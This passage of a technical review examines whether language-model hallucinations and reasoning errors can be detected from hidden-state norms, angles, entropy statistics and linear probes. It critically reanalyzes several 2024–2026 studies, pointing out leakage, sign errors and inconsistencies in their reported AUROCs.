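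For the state (3, 1, 1, 1), the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the first two steps give (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The state (6, 2, 2, 2) gives the same result. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and the added constant. It divides by the root mean square, √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d), which also removes the overall scale.

Layer normalization uses the coordinates of one state, whereas standardization uses one coordinate over many examples. Layer normalization therefore doesn't shrink a massive activation relative to its neighbors. In the example with a coordinate of 1,000, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by 15.7, so the large one becomes 64 and a typical one becomes 0.06.

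Length can still affect later layers, because the model adds each part's output to the original state, not to the normalized copy, and the same output turns a longer state less. For example, adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns the state by 45 degrees, but adding it to (10, 0) turns it by less than 6 degrees.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much models rely on this rescaling. In GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced each state's own standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and retrained briefly after each replacement. On filtered text, the final models' prediction loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. On unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, apparently because it was extremely overconfident on a few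 sequences.

### Neurons that lower confidence by adding length

Stolfo and colleagues found a case in which the state's length does matter. Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer, which they call entropy neurons, write along directions that the output weights map to almost zero. These neurons hardly change any token's raw score directly, but they make the state longer. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the differences between scores.

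Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Berlin 0.1, odds of 9 to 1. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the final state, the difference between the two scores halves. The odds fall to 3 to 1, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Paris is still the top answer, but output entropy has risen from 0.47 to 0.81 bits.

To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each of six entropy neurons at its average activation and measured the change in prediction loss. They then repeated the test with the final normalization's divisor held constant. The effect became much smaller for the entropy neurons but not for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that GPT-2's entropy neurons stop working when the model no longer rescales each state by its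 length.

One GPT-2 neuron acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. When the input contained the same passage twice, limiting this neuron's activation during the second occurrence lowered output entropy by up to 70 per cent.

A large norm in the final state might therefore be a sign of doubt, although Stolfo and colleagues didn't test it as an error detector. Output entropy already reflects these neurons' effect, because the model computes its probabilities after the final normalization. The norm of a middle layer can't reflect it, because the neurons act only at the end of the network.

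### Angles and lengths for right and wrong answers

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, compared angles and lengths directly. The study uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. The model processes each question alone, with a correct answer, and with a wrong answer. Subtracting the question-only hidden state from each of the other two gives two displacement vectors, which show how far and in what direction each answer moved the state.

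In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the correct and wrong displacements had almost the same average length. The average ratio of their lengths was within 5.5 per cent of 1 at every depth reported, and usually within 2 per cent. The cosine between them fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers. If two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.7, their ends are 0.77 of that length apart, far more than a 2 per cent difference in length alone could produce.

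Linear probes distinguished correct from wrong answers with a peak accuracy between 0.74 and 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. Marín didn't test displacement length as a detector, but the reported ratios allow a rough estimate. If the ratios are normally distributed, the correct answer has the longer displacement in 46 to 64 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Always choosing the answer with the longer displacement would do little better than guessing. The study doesn't report the norm of the whole hidden state, which is a different quantity.

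The large angle may not be specific to errors, because any two different answers would probably move the state in somewhat different directions. Marín acknowledges that the study needs a control that replaces the answer with an unrelated word.

It is also unclear which token Marín measured. Marín describes the answers as single tokens, but the examples are whole sentences. The cosine between displacements is 1.00 at the embedding layer, where two different words would normally have different embeddings. That value would make sense if the measured token was the full stop that ends both sentences. In that case the answers also differed in wording and length, and the probes could have used those differences. The experiment used supplied answers, and Marín leaves open whether the same pattern appears when a model writes its own.

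In correct answers, 60 to 65 per cent of attention went to words that Marín had marked as decisive, compared with 42 to 46 per cent in wrong answers. Attention entropy could miss this difference.

### How much norms vary

Guda measured the spread of hidden-state norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using the last token of 40 prompts per model. The standard deviation was between 2.3 and 3.6 per cent of the average norm. Independent coordinates of equal variance would give about 1.1 per cent for a model with 4,096 coordinates, so real norms vary two to three times as much as this simple theory predicts. The variation is still small, which seems to limit how much information the norm can hold.

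Errors can be detectable even when norms vary little. If norms average 100 with a standard deviation of 3, and errors have norms 3 units higher on average, the norm has an AUROC of 0.76. Large constant coordinates can also make the relative spread look small by raising the average. The prompts were also similar to each other, since they came from a set of 14 questions, each rephrased in 16 ways. Guda's measurements don't compare right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the variation in norms is related to errors.

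Guda also changed hidden states to test whether their direction or length had more effect on behavior. The experiment changed more than 99 per cent of the dimensions, sparing only a few directions closely tied to the next token and to the main differences between prompts. In ten models, shuffling coordinates and flipping signs in the changed part, which roughly preserves its length, left 6 per cent of outputs unchanged, while halving its length left 39 per cent unchanged. In a separate test on a single prediction, shuffling changed the next-token probabilities 60 times as much as halving did.

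Some of that gap arises because shuffling moves a vector farther than halving does, by about 1.4 times its length compared with 0.5 times. For small changes, the effect on the probabilities grows with the square of the distance, which would account for a factor of eight. Normalization also undoes much of the halving before the next part of the model uses the state.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changing the angle of hidden states with changing their length, moving the states the same distance in both cases. Changes of angle raised prediction loss up to 42.9 times as much as changes of length. But changes of length did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "the keys are" and "the keys is". At one size of change, altering lengths lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent, while altering angles lowered it by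 1.6 per cent. Whether length matters may therefore depend on the kind of mistake.

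## Controlled experiments with supplied answers and planted errors

Measurements of angles and lengths indicate only indirectly how well a detector would work. Three studies from 2026 compare detectors directly under controlled conditions. In two, a model reads right and wrong answers from a benchmark, and in the third, a model continues an arithmetic problem that may contain a planted mistake. Linear probes beat the hand-designed statistics by a wide margin in all three, but some of the statistics had little chance of succeeding.

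### Scores on the same supplied answers

Lee and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, 20,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval, and 5,848 replies from FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply should stick to a source text. The probes used the hidden state of the last token.

Logistic regression at the best layer averaged an AUROC of 0.952 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Output entropy averaged 0.529, perplexity 0.533 and EigenScore 0.565. The best label-free method, which asked the model whether the answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true", averaged 0.660 and reached 0.812 on HaluEval.

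Other results from the same study help to separate the effect of the probe's richer input from that of its error labels.

| Input | No error labels | Error labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary numbers | Output entropy: 0.529 | Twelve numbers describing norms: 0.773 |
| Full hidden state | Two direction-finding methods: 0.537 and 0.606 | Logistic regression: 0.952 |

To get the twelve numbers, Lee and colleagues plotted the norm of the hidden state at every layer, fitted a cubic curve, and recorded features such as its curvature and how far the norms lay from it. A logistic regression trained on these features reached 0.773, so norms contain information about which supplied answers are wrong. The two direction-finding methods, CCS and HaloScope, had the full hidden state but no error labels, and did much worse. Labels therefore seem to account for a large part of the probe's advantage over raw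 entropy. The split is only rough, because the upper row compares an entropy with a set of norms, and HaloScope was used outside its intended setting.

Training on error labels did not guarantee good detection either. The ICR Probe, which also trains on them, reached only 0.578. A simpler set of similar features, made of norm ratios and cosines between neighboring layers, reached 0.798.

Lee and colleagues repeated the probe experiment on 25 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the best-layer AUROC rose from 0.865 for the smallest model to 0.979 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. They describe the rise with size as monotonic, but there are exceptions. On HaluEval, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 0.965, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.970.

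Answer length can't explain these results. Length alone had an AUROC between 0.511 and 0.610, and removing its linear effect changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. The wording of some answers could still reveal that they are wrong. Leakage between the training and test sets may also help the probe, because the dataset contains about five answers to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

Aiersilan used instruction-tuned versions of the same three models, compressed to four bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models. FEVER contains claims that people checked against Wikipedia, and the synthetic set contains simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets.

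| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

A small neural network's performance never differed from the linear probe's by more than 0.01. Aiersilan estimates that fixing one well-chosen layer per model in advance would lower the probes' performance by at most 0.02.

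The near-perfect synthetic scores probably overstate how well the probe detects errors. The 400 items come from only 78 facts, each with one true and one false version. That gives 156 different statements, so many must appear more than once. Aiersilan split the data by label, not by fact, so many of the test statements were probably also in the probe's training data.

### Why some statistics scored near chance

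EigenScore failed in Aiersilan's test because its calculation does not use the supplied answer. Chen and colleagues designed it to judge the model's own answers. Self-consistency, which measures how well several sampled answers agree, has the same limitation and scored between 0.425 and 0.541.

Lee and colleagues must have used EigenScore differently from the original method. Their version scored 0.594 on the 20,000 HaluEval replies, where chance variation would be about 0.004. A score based only on the prompt couldn't be that far above chance if every prompt appeared once with a right reply and once with a wrong one. They ran all methods on the same saved hidden states, so they may have applied the formula to states from the supplied replies. In that case, their 0.565 average doesn't measure how well the original method works.

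A different problem affects the score from *LLM-Check*, which had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on all three of Lee and colleagues' datasets. An uninformative score that was computed correctly would usually have an AUROC slightly above or below 0.500, and with datasets of this size, the chance that all three would round to 0.500 is roughly one in a thousand. A constant score would give exactly 0.500, because AUROC counts each tie as half. One possible cause is a missing input, since the scores that Sriramanan and colleagues proposed need all the tokens of a text or their attention weights, and Lee and colleagues extracted only the last token's hidden state. Until someone checks, these results are poor evidence against the method.

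Yeats and colleagues computed the hidden score from *LLM-Check*, which measures the spread of hidden states, over whole texts. It detected the largest errors in supplied multiplication answers with an AUROC of 0.92, but its AUROC on word-counting questions was only 0.53. Pooling mathematics, history and counting gave 0.57, because the score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Correcting for this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself, as described earlier, raised the pooled AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96.

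Attention entropy is the other simple statistic that succeeded. Aiersilan placed a passage of background knowledge before each HaluEval question, while the other datasets had no such passage. If the passage supports the supplied answer, the answer's last token can put most of its attention on the matching words, which lowers the entropy. If nothing in the passage matches, attention spreads out.

The signal was strongest in the first layer for all three models. Attention there works on token embeddings that no earlier layer has processed, so it can do little more than match similar tokens. The signal may therefore mostly reflect whether the end of the answer also occurs in the passage. That would be useful for checking answers against a document, but it would miss wrong answers that reuse the passage's words or repeat its mistakes.

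### How much of the signal is a mean shift

Lee and colleagues also examined what information the probe uses. The mean shift alone had an average AUROC of 0.834. Adding four more directions raised this to 0.891, and unpenalized logistic regression on all coordinates reached 0.928.

The AUROC of 0.834 is consistent with the reported separations of 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations (1.16 to 1.69 in the detailed results). For normal distributions with equal spread, *AUROC = Φ(d/√2)*, which gives 0.80 for a separation *d* of 1.2 and 0.87 for 1.6. Applying the formula to each of the nine combinations gives an average of 0.857, which is slightly too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from TruthfulQA, where the formula predicts 0.87 to 0.88 and the measured values are about 0.82. Measuring the separation on the same answers that defined the direction would inflate it, especially on TruthfulQA, the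 smallest dataset. The distributions are also not quite normal.

In another of the paper's comparisons, a mean-difference method scores 0.893 on TruthfulQA, well above the mean-shift projection's average of 0.818 on the same dataset. The two methods presumably differ in some detail of processing, so the scores give only a rough estimate of how much of the signal lies along the mean shift.

The mean shift accounts for less than 3 per cent of the total variance, so a norm could fail to detect it. It could still be a prominent direction, because an average direction among 4,096 accounts for 0.024 per cent of the variance, and 3 per cent would be over 100 times that.

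The signal is also spread across many coordinates. A probe limited to 100 coordinates chosen at random had an AUROC of 0.840, about as good as the mean-shift projection, and a probe using 200 selected coordinates reached 0.933. When Lee and colleagues selected the 20 best coordinates separately in each of five folds, only four were chosen in all five.

The fall to 0.499 without the mean shift doesn't rule out other signals, because equal averages force a fitted linear probe towards chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about checking whether image data still reveal a private attribute, and adds that nonlinear predictors may still recover it.

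Linear signals can also survive within subgroups when the overall averages are equal. Suppose wrong answers raise a coordinate by 1 on history questions and lower it by 1 on science questions. With equally many questions in each subject, right and wrong answers have the same overall average, so a single linear probe fails, but a separate probe for each subject would work. Tests by He and colleagues showed this pattern in all four general image models they examined. After they equalized the overall averages with the method from *LEACE*, the private attribute was still detectable among images that shared another label.

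To check for nonlinear signals, Lee and colleagues used the small neural network mentioned earlier. Its score on the intact hidden states was within 0.002 of the linear probe's, which is good evidence that a more complex detector gains little in this setting. There may still be signals other than the mean shift, because a second signal that flagged the same answers would not raise the score. Training the network on hidden states with the mean shift removed would test this directly.

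They also compared the 20 largest variances for right answers with those for wrong answers. The correlations were 0.964 to 0.982, which they take as evidence against a difference in spread. But correlation ignores overall scale. If every variance were 10 per cent larger for wrong answers, the correlation would be exactly 1, and the norm might still separate the classes.

Choosing layers by the gap between the class averages is unreliable. Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.943 with the five layers that had the largest separation along the mean shift, and 0.954 with the five layers whose probes did best in cross-validation. In several of Aiersilan's tests, the distance between averages relative to the spread was greatest at the embedding layer, even though the two classes overlapped heavily there. At that layer, the last token's vector depends only on which token it is.

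### Planted mistakes and their consequences

Goel and colleagues generated 500 arithmetic problems from twelve templates, each with two to four steps. The model is given the question and an answer to an earlier step, either correct or wrong, and must continue from there. Pairing the two versions controls for question difficulty. The study covers two Llama models and two Qwen models, one of them tested with and without a "thinking" mode that writes out its reasoning.

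Probes detected the planted mistakes with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997. The six output signals included entropy, log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. The best of them scored between 0.574 and 0.694, depending on the model.

Some of the output results look doubtful. Peak entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both Llama models on two different targets, which again suggests a constant or missing value. For the thinking model the AUROC was 0.308, so peak entropy tended to be lower after a planted mistake, and reversing the score would give 0.692. Even if every doubtful score were reversed, the gap to the probes would remain large.

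Two controls support the probe results. In the first, Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split, and AUROC changed by at most 0.003. In the second, they trained the probes on four kinds of mistake and tested them on the fifth, and AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 1.000. The probes perfectly detected values that were in the wrong unit or ten times too large, perhaps because these values are often conspicuously large. Off-by-one results are a better test, with AUROC between 0.916 and 0.992.

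A probe can detect most planted mistakes from the numbers and units in the prompt, without any attention or feed-forward computation by the model. At the embedding layer, which comes before that computation, the average embedding over the whole prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.91 in Qwen2.5-3B. That average reflects only which tokens occur and how often. The last token's embedding had an AUROC of 0.500, as it should if every prompt ends with the same token.

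At the last token, AUROC rose by 0.38 to 0.41 after a single layer, reaching about 0.9. Goel and colleagues regard this jump as a striking sign of computation. But the average embedding does equally well, so the first layer may only be moving information about the earlier tokens to the last position. The later rise from about 0.9 to 0.99 is better evidence that the model does something like checking the arithmetic.

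The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether a planted mistake would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. A mistake spoiled the answer if the model got the unaltered problem right but got it wrong when it contained the mistake.

Goel and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and saying, but the result is weaker than that phrase suggests, partly because the probe's training labels recorded only whether a mistake was present. The probe learned to give all mistakes a high score, and nothing in its training taught it to rank harmful ones above harmless ones. Training a second probe on failures would show whether the hidden states predict them.

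There were also very few failures. Each model produced 258 answers under three conditions, which implies 86 problems. Without thinking, Qwen3-4B solved 25 problems unaltered (29.1 per cent) and 24 with a planted mistake (27.9 per cent). With thinking, it solved 11 unaltered and one with a planted mistake, so there were at most 11 failures. With ten failures among 86 problems, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a moderately useful signal could have gone unnoticed.

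The paper's formula also counts every problem that isn't a failure as a success, so the comparison group includes problems the model can't solve in either version. For the thinking model, these would make up nearly the whole group. The AUROC would then mostly compare solvable problems with unsolvable ones, rather than measure whether the model recovers from a mistake.

The models' written answers did not help identify errors either. When the four models answered without thinking first, none expressed doubt in any of its 258 answers. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave the highest or lowest values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

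### Using a learned direction on other data

A probe that had learned a general sign of error should work on a new dataset. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the mean shifts of different datasets had an average absolute cosine of 0.116. Random directions would give about 0.013, so the shifts are related, but only slightly. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on one dataset and then adapted with 500 labeled examples from another averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Comparing the adapted probes with probes trained from scratch on the same 500 examples would help show whether the original training helped.

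Lee and colleagues believe the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. They split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories and found that the halves' mean shifts had a cosine of 0.849. But the halves also share a format, a source and a style of wrong answer. If the probe relied on these features, the cosine within TruthfulQA would also be high, so the result fits both explanations.

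The direction failed on answers that the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and 370 of its answers were wrong. The mean shift from supplied answers scored the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.477, which is within chance variation of 0.5. It had a cosine of −0.095 with the mean shift computed from the model's own answers. For this model and dataset, the pilot rules out training on supplied pairs and using the same direction to monitor what the model writes. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still succeed.

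An earlier study found better transfer, though between two similar datasets. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used a separate "observer" model to read a text and a final sentence that either fits it or doesn't. A linear probe on the observer's hidden state at the last full stop reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found.) A probe trained on one news set lost little accuracy on the other, while a word-overlap measure fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

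On stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the probe's F1 was 0.75. Lookback Lens, which trains a classifier on how much each attention head attends to the source, scored 0.48. Both methods used labels, so labels can't explain the difference. If half the endings are contradictory, though, flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. Language models were prompted to write both the faithful and the false sentences, and O'Neill and colleagues warn that this may have made detection easier.

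### Changing hidden states and acting on alarms

If a model uses a direction, moving hidden states along it should change the model's behavior. As described earlier, Lee and colleagues' mean shift changed TruthfulQA scores more than ten random directions did. At the strongest settings, adding it gave a higher score than any random direction, and subtracting it gave a lower score than any of them. The sign is unclear, however, because the paper defines the mean shift as the hallucinated average minus the factual one but describes adding it as a move away from hallucination. If the definition is right, moving hidden states towards the hallucinated average made the model more truthful.

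O'Neill and colleagues added their probe's direction to a model's activations while it summarized news. Steering one way raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86 per cent. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 35 per cent, but 84 per cent of those summaries repeated themselves. The probe also gave its lowest scores to repetitive passages in ordinary text. The direction may therefore partly track whether a sentence adds new information, since a sentence that only repeats the source can't contradict it.

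Goel and colleagues left the hidden states alone and used the probe as an alarm. It went off for 96 to 100 per cent of planted mistakes, and they tried three responses. For Qwen2.5-3B, they report the effect on 65 problems with a planted mistake:

| Response to an alarm | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check again | 0 | 0 |
| Redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
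| Write several continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the previous step had the largest net gain, five answers, but spoiled nearly as many as it corrected. It corrected seven answers and spoiled one when the error was a wrong unit, but corrected two and spoiled four when a percentage was taken from the wrong base. Goel and colleagues prefer writing several continuations because it rarely does harm, and on Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and spoiled none. With so few changes, the responses could easily rank differently on another set of problems.

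## Tests on the models' own answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX* is the largest study designed to compare supplied-answer tests with own-answer tests. It covers 22 detectors, six datasets and 12 models, but it runs all 22 detectors only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other 11 models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, it runs four detectors on two datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe four of the datasets as tests on supplied answers and the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as tests on freely written answers. The table gives some of their AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

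| Detector | Works from | Error labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden state | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | Hidden states at four layers | Yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | Hidden states of ten sampled answers | Yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | Hidden states of sampled answers | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
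| HalluShift, one cosine | Hidden states at two layers | No | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text of ten sampled answers | No | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability | Next-token probabilities | No | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Text-only control | Words of the answers | No | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

Unlike the original, the version of SAPLMA used here is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state. SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions between sampled answers.

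The two probes perform much better than the label-free scores on HaluBench, but they too are near chance on RAGTruth. However, the paper contains several contradictions, and both datasets differ from its description of them.

### What the text-only control does to high scores

The text-only control represents each answer by the words in it, with rare words counting for more, and computes a cosine:

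*score = cos(words of the wrong answer, words of the reference answer)*

This score reaches 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on a medical one. A high AUROC on HaluEval is poor evidence that hidden states register falsehood, because a comparison of words does equally well. This applies to DRIFT's 0.96 and to the AUROCs of at least 0.997 that Aiersilan found with probes on supplied HaluEval answers. It also applies to the original HalluShift, a trained network. Dasgupta and colleagues report that it is 92 per cent accurate on HaluEval questions.

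When Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is their most direct comparison of the two settings.

The control can't prove that a particular detector relied on wording. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, although the same shortcut was available to it. That score is also far below Aiersilan's near-perfect result with almost the same kind of probe. The prompts may explain the gap, since Aiersilan shows the model one answer at a time, while PARALLAX puts the right and wrong answers in the same prompt.

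As printed, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, which can't separate the right answer from the wrong one, so the actual calculation must have been different. The formula also needs the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have. A classifier trained on the words of the answers, without the reference, would be a fairer test of how well the wording alone predicts which answer is right.

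### Who wrote the answers

RAGTruth and HaluBench both already include answers. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models, in which paid annotators marked every passage that the source text didn't support. None of those six models is among the 12 in PARALLAX. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (*Lynx*, 2024) assembled HaluBench from six existing datasets. For four of them, they used GPT-4o to change correct answers slightly so that they no longer matched their sources.

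PARALLAX uses the datasets' own labels, which apply only to the original answers. Llama-3.3-70B must therefore have read answers written by other models, so both of these are supplied-answer tests. RAGTruth is still more realistic than most such tests because its errors arose naturally.

About 10,000 of HaluBench's 15,000 items come from HaluEval. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 items at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval, which would explain why the text-only control reaches 0.77 there. (They report about 0.50 for the control on both datasets in their text, but use 0.77 in their table and their checks on individual results.) It would also fit their finding that the best detector's AUROC on HaluBench had already leveled off at 20 training examples. A probe can learn a direction from so few examples only if the difference is large, and a difference in wording could easily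 be that large.

Even so, the probes beat the control by 0.14 on HaluBench, and the result holds across models. SAPLMA scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on the 12 models, with an average of 0.88, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. The paper's best-supported result is that, on these supplied answers, trained probes detect a signal that word comparison and the label-free scores miss. The evidence from TruthfulQA is much weaker. SAPLMA averaged 0.71 there, compared with 0.69 for the control, and scored below the control on five of the 12 models.

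EigenScore's 0.50 on HaluBench is weak evidence about the method, because EigenScore ignores the supplied answer. The appendix also gives a temperature of 0 for all text generation. At that setting the model always picks its most likely token, so the sampled answers would be identical and EigenScore would have no spread to measure.

### Near chance on RAGTruth

The paper's text says every detector scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for a trained detector called PRISM. With 500 responses, 153 of them in the smaller class, an uninformative detector's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so chance can't explain the 0.78. Either activation variance works on RAGTruth, or the table contains a mistake.

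The probes' failure is also strange because a detector could beat chance on RAGTruth just by recognizing which model wrote a response. In the full dataset, about 6 per cent of the question-answering and summarization responses from the two GPT models contain a hallucination, compared with 41 per cent of those from the other four models. A detector that recognized only GPT's style would have an AUROC of about 0.68. SAPLMA and DRIFT scored 0.46 and 0.47, so they didn't learn even this distinction, unless the 500 responses came from only some of the six models.

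Response length may be part of the explanation. Responses average about 130 words, and one with hallucinations typically has only two marked passages. DRIFT averages over all the tokens of a response, which dilutes any effect confined to a few of them. This would explain why DRIFT did not detect the hallucinations, but not why it did not detect the difference between writers.

### One cosine or the whole difference

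The reduced HalluShift that PARALLAX tests keeps only one cosine distance between two upper layers. DRIFT takes the states at 60, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of the model's depth, which make six pairs, and keeps three things for each pair:

*state at the later layer − state at the earlier layer, the cosine between them, the length of the difference*

For Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT uses 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers. It standardizes them and fits a logistic regression to the error labels.

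The cosine does not capture which way the state moves. For example, suppose the state starts at (1, 0) and moves to (1, 1) when the answer is right and to (1, −1) when it is wrong. The cosine between the starting and final states is 0.71 in both cases, but the differences between them are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a linear probe can separate.

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.60 higher than HalluShift's, and more than half of that gap comes from the sign of HalluShift's score. HalluShift treats a larger turn between layers as evidence of hallucination. On HaluBench the wrong answers had smaller turns, so the score ranked them backwards and got 0.31. Reversing it would give 0.69. A logistic regression on a single number can change AUROC only by choosing the sign, so 0.69 is also what HalluShift could reach with error labels. The remaining 0.22 comes from DRIFT's richer input.

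No single sign works best on every dataset. Reversing the sign of HalluShift's output would help on TruthfulQA, where the method scores 0.43, but hurt slightly on RAGTruth, where it scores 0.52.

Activation variance has an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, or 0.73 if the score is reversed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out that the false answers in TruthfulQA are popular myths, which a model repeats confidently, so its sampled answers vary less when it is wrong. A score that treats high variance as a sign of error would therefore have an AUROC below 0.5. But they describe this detector as a logistic regression trained on error labels, which would learn that low variance goes with error. Perhaps they actually used a score whose direction was fixed in advance.

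The train-test split is another possible cause. The dataset has one right and one wrong answer to each of 817 questions, and the variance of sampled answers depends only on the question. If one copy of a question is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector learns the opposite of the label it will be tested on.

DRIFT's use of differences between layers seems to matter less than its training. A version that joins the states from three of the four layers without subtracting them scored 0.911 on HaluBench, compared with 0.915 for DRIFT and 0.911 for SAPLMA, which uses one layer and one token. This makes sense because any weighted sum of the differences is also a weighted sum of the states.

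### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six. Rows show the training set and columns the test set.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
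| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The probes average 0.50 across the 30 tests on datasets they weren't trained on. The highest score, 0.725, is for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, which is to be expected if most of HaluBench is HaluEval. Three probes score between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, so a learned direction can also point the wrong way on new data. All three also scored below 0.5 on their own datasets, so they had probably learned some incidental feature of format or length.

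The diagonal should match the main results, but it doesn't. DRIFT scores 0.640 on HaluEval here and 0.96 in the main table. On HaluBench, it scores 0.804 here and 0.91 in the main table. A third table gives it 0.89 on MedHallu, where the main table has 0.55. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so small gaps between its detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Reasoning chains

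Three other studies do use answers that the tested model wrote, but none compares its probes with a norm, a coordinate entropy or EigenScore. They can therefore show how well probes work on a model's own errors, but not how much better probes are than activation statistics.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. They used 100 problems to train a logistic regression that predicts from the last token's hidden state whether the final answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, they compared the regression with five other methods on 200 new problems.

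| Method | Works from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden state, with error labels | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled solutions | Output | 0.823 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | Output | 0.721 |
| CCS | Hidden state, without error labels | 0.718 |
| Log-probability of the solution | Output | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | Output | 0.674 |

CCS is the only baseline that uses hidden states. It takes the same input as the probe, so the 0.235 gap between them comes from the labels and how each method finds its direction.

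The result for this model is among the best in the study.

| Model | Problems solved | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
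| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |

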